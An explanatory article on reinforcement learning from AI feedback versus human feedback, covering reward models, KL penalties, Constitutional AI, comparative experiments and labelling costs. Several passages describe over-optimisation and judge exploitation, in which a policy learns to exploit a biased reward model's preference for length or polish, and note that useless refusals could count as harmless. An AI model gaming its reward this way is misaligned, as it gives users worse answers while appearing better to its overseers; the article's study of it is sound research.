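# AI feedback in alignment training: how much human annotation it saves and whether it stays reliable under optimisation

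## What is AI feedback, and how is a model trained on it?

AI feedback is one AI model's judgement of another model's output, used as a training signal where developers previously relied on human judgement. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), gives the example of a Llama model at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with scraps of web text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeding. AI feedback is used in the later stage, called post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant.

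Part of post-training teaches a model to imitate good answers. Another part uses comparisons, because for most requests nobody can write down in advance what makes one answer better than another, but almost anyone can look at two answers and pick one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices, use them to build a numerical score for answers, and train the model to raise its score. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the choices instead of a person. The rest of the method is nearly the same, so this section explains RLHF first.

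### One prompt through RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to the answers of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer is correct (Zuma left office in 2018), but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the preference.

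The standard method for using such choices comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate human demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to get comparisons, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs.

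From the pairs they trained a reward model, which is a language model whose output layer has given way to one that emits a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number it assigns to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, with $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller chose and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, ties these scores to the probability of the choice:

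$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

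Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the implied probability of the human choice is 0.82, and the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and the next update would shift them strongly towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

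Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The models were therefore close to matching how well one person predicts another's choices, but in more than a quarter of pairs they gave the higher score to the response the labeller rejected.

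Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model in training, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Even in RLHF, people never see most of the answers that training rewards. The score is a proxy reward, used in place of a judgement that nobody has made. To check whether the proxy still tracks answer quality, researchers have to compare it with a gold reward, a measure they trust more, such as fresh human ratings or a known answer.

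Maximising the proxy alone invites trouble, because the policy can drift towards odd answers on which the reward model happens to err upwards. So the objective contains a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after the imitation stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

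$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, uses $\beta = 0.05$, so an answer whose log-probability has risen by 20 nats must earn one extra point of reward to offset the penalty. With much larger reward models, $\beta = 0.0325$ worked better in the same experiments, consistent with earlier evidence that a better reward model lets the policy move further from the reference model without harm.

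Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Although the penalty does not correct the reward model's scores, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) says it should help because it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where those scores have some support.

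Ouyang and colleagues maximised the reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update and uses another network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used later method, drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so training favours only answers with above-average rewards.

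### When a model supplies the label

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the person who compared the two answers about South Africa. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, describes how this works. The researchers give a general-purpose language model some instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and both candidate answers, and finally a line asking it to name the better one. They read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than having it write out a verdict, and rescale them to sum to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, which carries more information than a bare choice.

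The order of the candidate answers can affect the model's choice, and Lee and colleagues found that this position bias was strongest in smaller models. To reduce it, they query the model twice, swapping the answers the second time, and average the two scores. If the Ramaphosa answer gets 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, its label is 0.8. They also found that having the model write out its reasoning before choosing consistently brought its labels closer to human ones.

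What happens to the label afterwards varies, and the differences between designs matter a good deal for reliability.

In the original design the AI labels train a reward model, and everything downstream runs as in RLHF. The one change is in the loss, which must now accommodate a label of 0.8. For a gap $\Delta$ between the two scores it becomes

$$-\,0.8\,\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; 0.2\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

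and this is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.8$, a gap of about 1.39. A hard label of 1 has no such resting point, since a wider gap always lowers the loss. Soft labels therefore pass on the labelling model's doubt, and the reward model ends up with less exaggerated scores. Lee and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a form of distillation, in which a small reward model absorbs the opinions of a large labeller. In their case PaLM 2 Large did the labelling and the reward models grew out of PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

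This design has the same weakness as RLHF. The reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote at the start, but the policy's answers become less and less like these as training changes it. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". A developer can collect new labels and retrain the reward model at intervals, but this takes time.

A developer can instead leave out the reward model and let an AI judge, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers, score each one as the policy writes it. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. They prompt the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10, take the probability $P(i \mid y,x)$ it assigns to each rating, and compute the average

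$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

before rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. A judge that puts half its probability on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9 yields 7.7. Nothing here goes stale in the sense above, because no training set of early answers exists. But the judge must run on every answer that the policy samples, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model to save computation. And the policy now trains against the judge itself. If some turn of phrase wins high marks undeservedly, training will find it, a failure known as judge exploitation.

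A judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, often one list per prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator might make, for five obscure artefacts from different cultures and periods. It has ten items. Five are hard rules, among them that the response contains exactly five artefacts, and the rest are looser principles about clarity and engaging language. In a simple version the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion $j$, giving $c_j = 1$ or $0$, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

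$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This approach is appealing because counting artefacts is a far narrower job than grading an essay from 1 to 10. But the principles at the bottom of the list are still matters of taste, and a model usually writes the list. Lambert quotes one prompt, for science questions, that has a model turn a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria.

### Best-of-n and verifiable rewards

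A proxy reward can also be used to select answers without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model or judge scores them all, and the user gets the top one. The distribution of selected answers differs from the policy's ordinary distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples. Raising $n$ puts more optimisation pressure on the score, since a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the scorer overrates. Researchers like the method because they can study how a proxy fails by varying $n$, without a training run for each setting.

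Verifiable rewards require no judgement of quality. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Lambert dates the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to his own group's work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024, and credits DeepSeek's R1 model with making the practice famous. On the South African question, a checker could look for the name Ramaphosa and ignore length and tone, but it could not score answers to the curator's request. Much of the recent interest in judges and rubrics comes from the wish to extend this kind of training to fields without answer keys. Tasks that do have a key can also provide a gold reward against which to test a judge.

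### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without resorting to canned refusals, and to do so without any human labels for harmlessness. In place of those labels, they wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles for judging answers. Under one of them, the better response is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

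The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, the researchers took a model that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model named an app. They then prompted the same model to criticise its reply against a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the reply. The rewritten version advised against the break-in on privacy and legal grounds. They repeated this four times per prompt and fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful.

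In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model then chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included a principle, again drawn at random. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

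Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, it tended to put almost all its probability on one answer, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%. By the arithmetic above, a 60% label corresponds to a target gap of only 0.4 between the two scores, so the clamp deliberately kept reward differences small.

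Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of this advantage may come from better instructions rather than from the AI labeller. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an engaged answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas the rival model's human labels were collected when workers simply picked the less harmful answer, and so probably rewarded evasion. People still supplied every helpfulness label, including those used to train the starting model, and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and call their reward model a hybrid.

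### Two claims that need one test

Advocates make two claims for AI feedback, the simpler being that it needs fewer human labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI label less than a cent. Lee and colleagues found that human raters liked RLAIF and RLHF models about equally, and concluded that the cheaper AI labels can be good enough.

The other claim is that AI feedback can hold off over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues proposed that developers automatically keep labelling the policy's latest answers so that the reward model stays up to date, and Lee and colleagues proposed the direct judge to avoid the same staleness. Both proposals address an outdated reward, but neither helps if the labelling model is wrong about the new answers too.

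Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but a consistent error in the labelling model remains however many labels are collected, and reinforcement learning is efficient at finding it. Bai and colleagues saw something like this in their first experiments. When they trained the policy for too long, it responded harshly to harmful prompts or fell back on boilerplate, assuring people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

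So we can conclude little from the price per label. By Lambert's figures, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model, but the developer is paying for a trained policy. If that policy is good only up to some point in training, someone has to find that point, and any human labels used to find it should be included in the cost. An experiment that stops early can miss the problem, because a lightly trained policy may never produce the answers that the labelling model misjudges. A fair test has to count the human labels and optimise the policy heavily in the same experiment.

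## Does AI feedback train as good a model as human feedback?

To compare AI and human feedback directly, researchers need two policies that differ only in who labelled their training pairs, and people to judge which policy writes better answers. Lee and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind, released in 2023 and published in 2024. The labeller and both policies came from PaLM 2, a Google model family that dates from 2023 and is now old.

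The experiment covered summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, the researchers took an existing set of human comparisons (about 92,000 pairs of summaries, and more than 40,000 pairs of replies for each kind of dialogue) and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. All the policies started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For the summary task, this model had already been trained to imitate the human-written summaries in the Reddit dataset; for dialogue, it had been trained to follow instructions. The starting model was also the baseline.

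Lee and colleagues trained the policies with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, for eight passes through the prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. From each run they picked four saved versions that scored well on the proxy reward, used a language model to estimate how often each one beat the baseline, read about a dozen answers themselves, and kept the version that looked best. Their comparison therefore doesn't show what happens to either kind of policy when training continues past that point.

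Human raters then ranked the answers from the different policies, with no ties allowed. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 items across all the tests. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe.

| Result | Raw | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
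| Summaries: AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback beats human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

The length correction matters because both kinds of training made the summaries longer, from 132 characters on average to just over 160, and raters tend to like longer answers. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. On summaries, this correction lowered the win rate from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback. In both cases, more than half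 of the margin above 50% was associated with length. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from either kind of feedback after correcting for length.

On the first two tasks, the raw differences between the policies were not statistically significant, but this does not show that the policies are equally good. A comparison based on 500 items has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a small but real advantage would be easy to miss. The same AI-feedback recipe beat the summary baseline 71% of the time in the main test and 67% of the time in a separate one, which gives some idea of the spread.

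AI feedback's advantage on harmlessness is too large to be due to chance. But the raters judged only whether an answer was harmful, so a useless refusal would have counted as a success.

### Why did the less accurate reward model do no worse?

Surprisingly, AI feedback produced policies that people liked as much as those trained on human feedback, and a better one on harmlessness, even though its reward models were worse at predicting human choices. Lee and colleagues tested the reward models on human comparisons held out from training. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the answer people had chosen 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue (76.0% against 67.8%) and narrower for harmless dialogue (72.1% against 69.7%).

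The test favours human labels, which is part of the explanation. The held-back comparisons come from the same pool of annotators as the human training labels, so a reward model can gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, even those unrelated to quality. But this can't be the full explanation, because the same mismatch appeared between two sets of AI labels. Labels from a prompt that only asked which summary was better produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy. Labels from a longer prompt, which defined good summaries and asked for reasoning first, produced one with 74.2%. Yet after reinforcement learning, raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction.

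Labels from the longer prompt matched human choices slightly more often than labels from the plain prompt (78.0% against 76.1%). Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% rate at which human annotators agree with one another, but they measured it only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, so the comparison probably favours the model.

Accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicts how well a reward model will train a policy, because it weights every pair equally, while reinforcement learning depends on how the reward model scores the answers the policy writes. A reward model that is wrong on a quarter of pairs can still improve the policy if its errors are scattered, while one with fewer errors can harm it if they all favour the same fault. Lee and colleagues concluded that the only real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the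 result.

They also repeated the summary experiment with a much worse labeller, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is the same size as the policy. It agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time. In 56% of pairs, it picked the same position even when the summaries were swapped, nearly always the second. The resulting policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time. After the length correction, it won 59% of the time, the same as with the large labeller.

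That result is encouraging for training on cheap labels, but it also weakens the main finding. If replacing a good labeller with a poor one barely changes the final policy, a tie between policies trained on human and AI labels is weaker evidence that the labels are equally good. The experiment with the two prompts suggests that label quality does matter, since a two-point difference in agreement went with a clear preference between policies. Each comparison involves only two policies, so neither is strong evidence.

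Combining human and AI labels did not appear to help either. When Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both, its policy beat the summary baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and raters showed no significant preference between the two policies. The researchers suggest other combinations, such as using far more AI labels than human ones, or training a policy on AI feedback first and then collecting human comparisons of its answers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) studies a different mixture, in which a weak model learns from a labelled set and then labels a much larger unlabelled one.

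Direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model and uses the AI judge's scores as the reward, worked better than RLAIF with a reward model. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the summary policy beat the baseline 74% of the time (65% after the length correction). Raters also preferred it 60% of the time (56% corrected) to a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from the same small model. Lee and colleagues think that the reward model captured the labeller's judgement imperfectly and then became less accurate as the policy changed. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time. They didn't compare direct scoring with human feedback directly, so 74% against the earlier 73% for human feedback doesn't show that direct scoring is better.

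### Does the gain come from a stronger teacher?

All these percentages depend on the baseline, and a poor baseline makes any further training look good. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the open-source work on AI feedback had this problem. Developers typically trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it using preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. They credited the large gains from the second step to reinforcement learning, but the gains might have come simply from using GPT-4, which had played no part in the first step.

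To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts fixed (about 46,000 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations) and varied what the strong model did. In one arm, the policy imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. This second step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. In another arm, the policy only imitated GPT-4's answers, on all the prompts. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

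AI feedback beat imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than ten points, but imitation of GPT-4 without feedback did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the preference labels, the feedback step added little or nothing. The pattern held when Claude replaced GPT-4. The test should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers, using the same prompt.

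Their explanation is that a policy can learn only from the answers in its comparisons. They illustrate it with a toy problem of 100 possible answers, in which a strong teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. If the labeller compares only pairs of the student's answers, it may rank them perfectly but never be given a really good one. Training the student to imitate the teacher gets it to a higher level directly.

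This criticism partly fits the Google experiment. Raters preferred the summaries of both trained policies to the human-written Reddit summaries about 80% of the time, so the baseline had learned from texts that were easy to beat. Nobody tested a policy trained only to imitate PaLM 2 Large. But the criticism doesn't fit the dialogue result, where a model improved by learning from its own scores, without a stronger model. So a gap between teacher and labeller can explain a lot of the reported gains, but it isn't necessary for all of them.

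Sharma and colleagues did not test human labels, and they warn against extending their result to human feedback. People find it much easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, so human comparisons can teach a policy things that human demonstrations don't contain. For a language model, writing an answer can take less compute than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them. So even if AI preference labels were as good as human ones, they might still be the wrong thing to ask an AI model for.

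### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

The Google experiment relied on raters' preferences, and a preferred answer can still be wrong. In *HRLAIF*, a Tencent study, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators which of two answers they preferred and, separately, whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning that it was honest and harmless and did what the prompt asked. GPT-3.5 labelled the training comparisons, and the policy was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with extra training in Chinese and English.

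After ordinary RLAIF, evaluators preferred the new policy to the model it started from 58.1% of the time, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The new answers were more detailed and better laid out. When the old answer was correct, evaluators preferred the new one for its extra explanation. For example, both models calculated $28.75 for a haircut and tip, but the new one also showed its working. In other cases, the added detail introduced mistakes. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the new policy added a commentary that misdescribed the poem, and evaluators marked the answer unsatisfactory.

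Li and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. When people checked samples of them, GPT-3.5 had been right on 78% of pairs for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. It tended to reward detail and attractive style rather than correctness. The researchers then gave it the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice problems. It first sorted the responses into right and wrong, then compared the reasoning only among the right ones, and the reward model learned nothing from pairs in which both were wrong. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. The new policy gave satisfactory answers 65.0% of the time and still won 56.9% of comparisons with the model it started from.

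The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall in satisfaction amounts to 11 answers and the eventual gain over the starting model to five. The results by category don't fit the explanation well either. Satisfaction on mathematics stayed at 25% throughout, and the biggest drops came in classification and extraction, which had 20 prompts each. However, automatic benchmarks support the overall finding. After 360 training steps, the average score on four of them had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 under ordinary RLAIF but stayed at 47.3 under the corrected version. Both versions got worse with further training.

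Li and colleagues showed that a policy can win more comparisons while giving fewer satisfactory answers. Lee and colleagues could not have detected this on their first two tasks, where they measured only preference. Li and colleagues had no policy trained on human labels, however, so they did not show that human feedback would have done better.

### Noise and bias

A labeller that is right on 56% of pairs might be guessing, or it might be consistently fooled by something. The two call for different remedies, and this is the point of Lambert's rule of thumb about noisy human labels and biased AI ones. Suppose that one answer is truly better than another by $\Delta$ points of quality. Label number $i$ reflects a perceived difference of

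$$d_i = \Delta + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is a bias common to every label from that source, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If we average $n$ labels, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Collecting more labels shrinks the second term and does nothing to the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in a pair is better by one point, but the other is longer and more polished. People have no bias but a large random error ($b = 0$, $\sigma = 3$), so a single person picks the better answer 63% of the time, and the average of 100 people picks it more than 99.9% of the time. The AI labeller is very consistent ($\sigma = 0.5$) but gives the polished answer 1.5 points it doesn't deserve ($b = -1.5$). One AI label is right 16% of the time. The average of 100 is practically never right, because averaging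 removes the random errors that sometimes offset the bias.

Now suppose that only one pair in five has this misleading polish, and that on the others the AI labeller has no bias and is right 98% of the time. It is then right on about 81% of all pairs, compared with 63% for the single person. Anyone who compared the two by the accuracy of their labels would choose the AI, and would then train a policy on a reward that favours polish.

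In practice nobody collects 100 labels for each pair. Training the reward model does the averaging instead, because it fits what the labels on many different pairs have in common, so a shared bias toward polished responses remains. The policy then learns to polish every response, and a fault that affected one pair in five comes to affect nearly all pairs.

One of Lee and colleagues' side experiments looks like a case of this. They averaged PaLM 2 Large's verdicts over 16 randomly sampled rationales for each pair. Agreement with human choices fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, depending on how random the sampling was. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produced worse reasoning. But 16 samples also did no better than four, which we would expect if the remaining errors were common to all the samples.

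Developers can correct for a bias they know about, but biases that nobody has thought to look for remain a problem. When the order of two responses was swapped, PaLM 2 Large still picked the same position in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. Averaging over both orders cancels much of that bias. The correct answers in the Tencent study similarly reduced bias in mathematics.

The rule is only approximate for both human and AI labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common errors in preference data, including human data. *RLHF-V* (2023), a study of models that handle images and text, divides human preference data into the behaviour people want, shallow biases and random variation. Random variation only increases the number of labels needed, but the biases lead models to "exploit trivial rewards".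 In the invented example, if people overrated polish by half a point, 100 of them would still get the answer right about 95% of the time. If they overrated it by more than a point, they too would settle on the wrong answer. AI labels are also less consistent than the rule suggests. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when annotators scored two answers separately and also ranked them against each other, the scores and the ranking disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both humans and AI models.

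If the labeller and the final raters share a bias, outputs that fit the bias will score higher in a preference test even if they are no better. The drop after the length correction suggests that this happened to some extent in the Google experiment, as much with human labels as with AI labels.

In the 2026 text of his book, Lambert reports that later studies, which tested reasoning as well as chat, got the best results by sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. He adds that no study has focused on the right balance across broader domains. Academic groups keep finding that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones, yet the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Their view is only weak evidence that human labels still add something, because they publish little of what they base it on. Lambert advises starting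 with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as the operation grows.

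## How much cheaper is AI feedback when the whole pipeline is counted?

The case for starting with AI feedback is mainly about price. Lee and colleagues worked out their estimate in an appendix, for a single comparison of two Reddit summaries. The prompt, which held the instructions, the post and both summaries, averaged 830 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning before it chose. They ran each comparison twice, with the summaries swapped. PaLM 2 did the actual labelling, but they used GPT-4's prices at the time, $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written:

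$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) \approx 0.057 \text{ dollars}$$

The estimate for human labels uses the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per thousand units of 50 words, or about $0.11 a unit. A post and its summaries averaged 304 words in total, so each human label cost about $0.67, almost 12 times as much as an AI label. Labelling 100,000 pairs would cost about $67,000 with human annotators and $5,700 with the model.

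The estimated cost of AI labelling may be too low. To label with reasoning, the model writes a rationale, then rereads the prompt with the rationale attached before choosing. The estimate seems to include only one reading of the prompt for each order of the responses. If the provider charged in full for the second reading, a label would cost about $0.11 and the ratio of human to AI cost would fall to six. Lee and colleagues also left out annotator training and the higher pay of experts, which would raise the human cost, and the work of setting up AI labelling, which would raise the AI cost.

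GPT-4's prices are out of date. In October 2026, Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, reported prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the small GPT-6 Luna. But newer models often write much more before they choose. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, trained a judge that wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average. The table recalculates the cost for 100,000 pairs, first with Lee and colleagues' 61 tokens of reasoning and then with 982.

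| Labelling model | Price per million tokens, read / written | 100,000 labels, 61 tokens of reasoning | 100,000 labels, 982 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | $5,700 | $16,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $2,300 | $11,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $450 | $2,300 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $23 | $115 |

So an AI label can now cost a small fraction of a cent, though one from the most expensive model with long reasoning can cost about twice what Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023. These prices change quickly. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the price of the previous Luna model fell from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens read on July 30, 2026, and its replacement halved that in September. Anthropic offers a discount for batch jobs, which suits labelling because nobody is waiting for the result.

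Human prices are less certain. Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label rises above $10 for some prompts, and this is the closest figure to a published price for expert preference labels. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats a newsletter's estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference labels for Llama 2. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 per pair. They divided the $60,000 or more that Anthropic paid crowdworkers for a 2022 red-teaming dataset, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, by its number of examples. Their figure is therefore a rough guess at what ordinary preference labels would cost today.

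At $1.30 each, 100,000 human labels cost $130,000. That is 57 times the price of Sol's longer labels and 11 times the price of Astra's. The second ratio is close to the one Lee and colleagues found in 2023. At $10 each, the human labels would cost $1 million.

### Comparisons that need correcting

Published savings often depend on what the researchers chose to count. Li and colleagues, the Tencent group, give ¥0.35 for corrected AI labelling of a whole prompt with nine answers, and ¥6.3 for human labelling of one pair of answers by three people. The two prices differ by a factor of 18 but cover different amounts of work. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so at ¥6.3 each the human price per prompt is ¥227, about 650 times the AI price. (Li and colleagues put it at about ¥150, which doesn't match their own price per pair.) But researchers don't have to buy 36 separate comparisons, since people can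 rank all nine answers together, as they did for InstructGPT.

The ¥0.35 also excludes human work that the method needs. The AI labeller relied on an answer key for mathematics and multiple choice. Public datasets usually include one, but somebody may have to write it for private data. Li and colleagues also had people check 500 pairs in each main category of prompt. At their rate for human labelling, checking the 1,500 pairs for multiple choice, mathematics and open questions alone would cost ¥9,450, more than the roughly ¥6,500 it cost to label all 18,500 prompts with the AI.

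Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, report a similar saving on a different task, training small classifiers to detect anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. They put the cost of 3,800 human training labels at $316. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, leaving 24,774 for training after they set aside the test items. The AI therefore supplied 6.5 times as many training labels at about a tenth of the cost, and three of the four classifiers scored better with the AI labels.

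The saving falls from 90% to about 40% when the test set is included. People labelled another 1,200 comments to measure how good the classifiers were, and both the human and AI versions of the project need those labels. Hakimi and colleagues divided the total human bill of $416 evenly by comment, but each test comment received three or six judgements and each training comment only one. Divided by judgement, the test set cost about $222 and the training labels $194. With $6 for filtering the comments, the whole human project comes to about $422 and the AI version to $256. The test set would be a smaller share of the cost in a larger project. This was also a classification task, and a classifier doesn't write anything, so it can't learn to produce text that exploits errors in its labels, as a policy can.

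Banerjee and colleagues come closer to the decision a developer faces by giving human and AI data the same annotation budget and comparing the resulting policies. An 8-billion-parameter model generated conversations and two answers for each, and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, chose between the answers. Each AI-labelled pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought about 98,000 AI-labelled pairs or 769 human-labelled ones.

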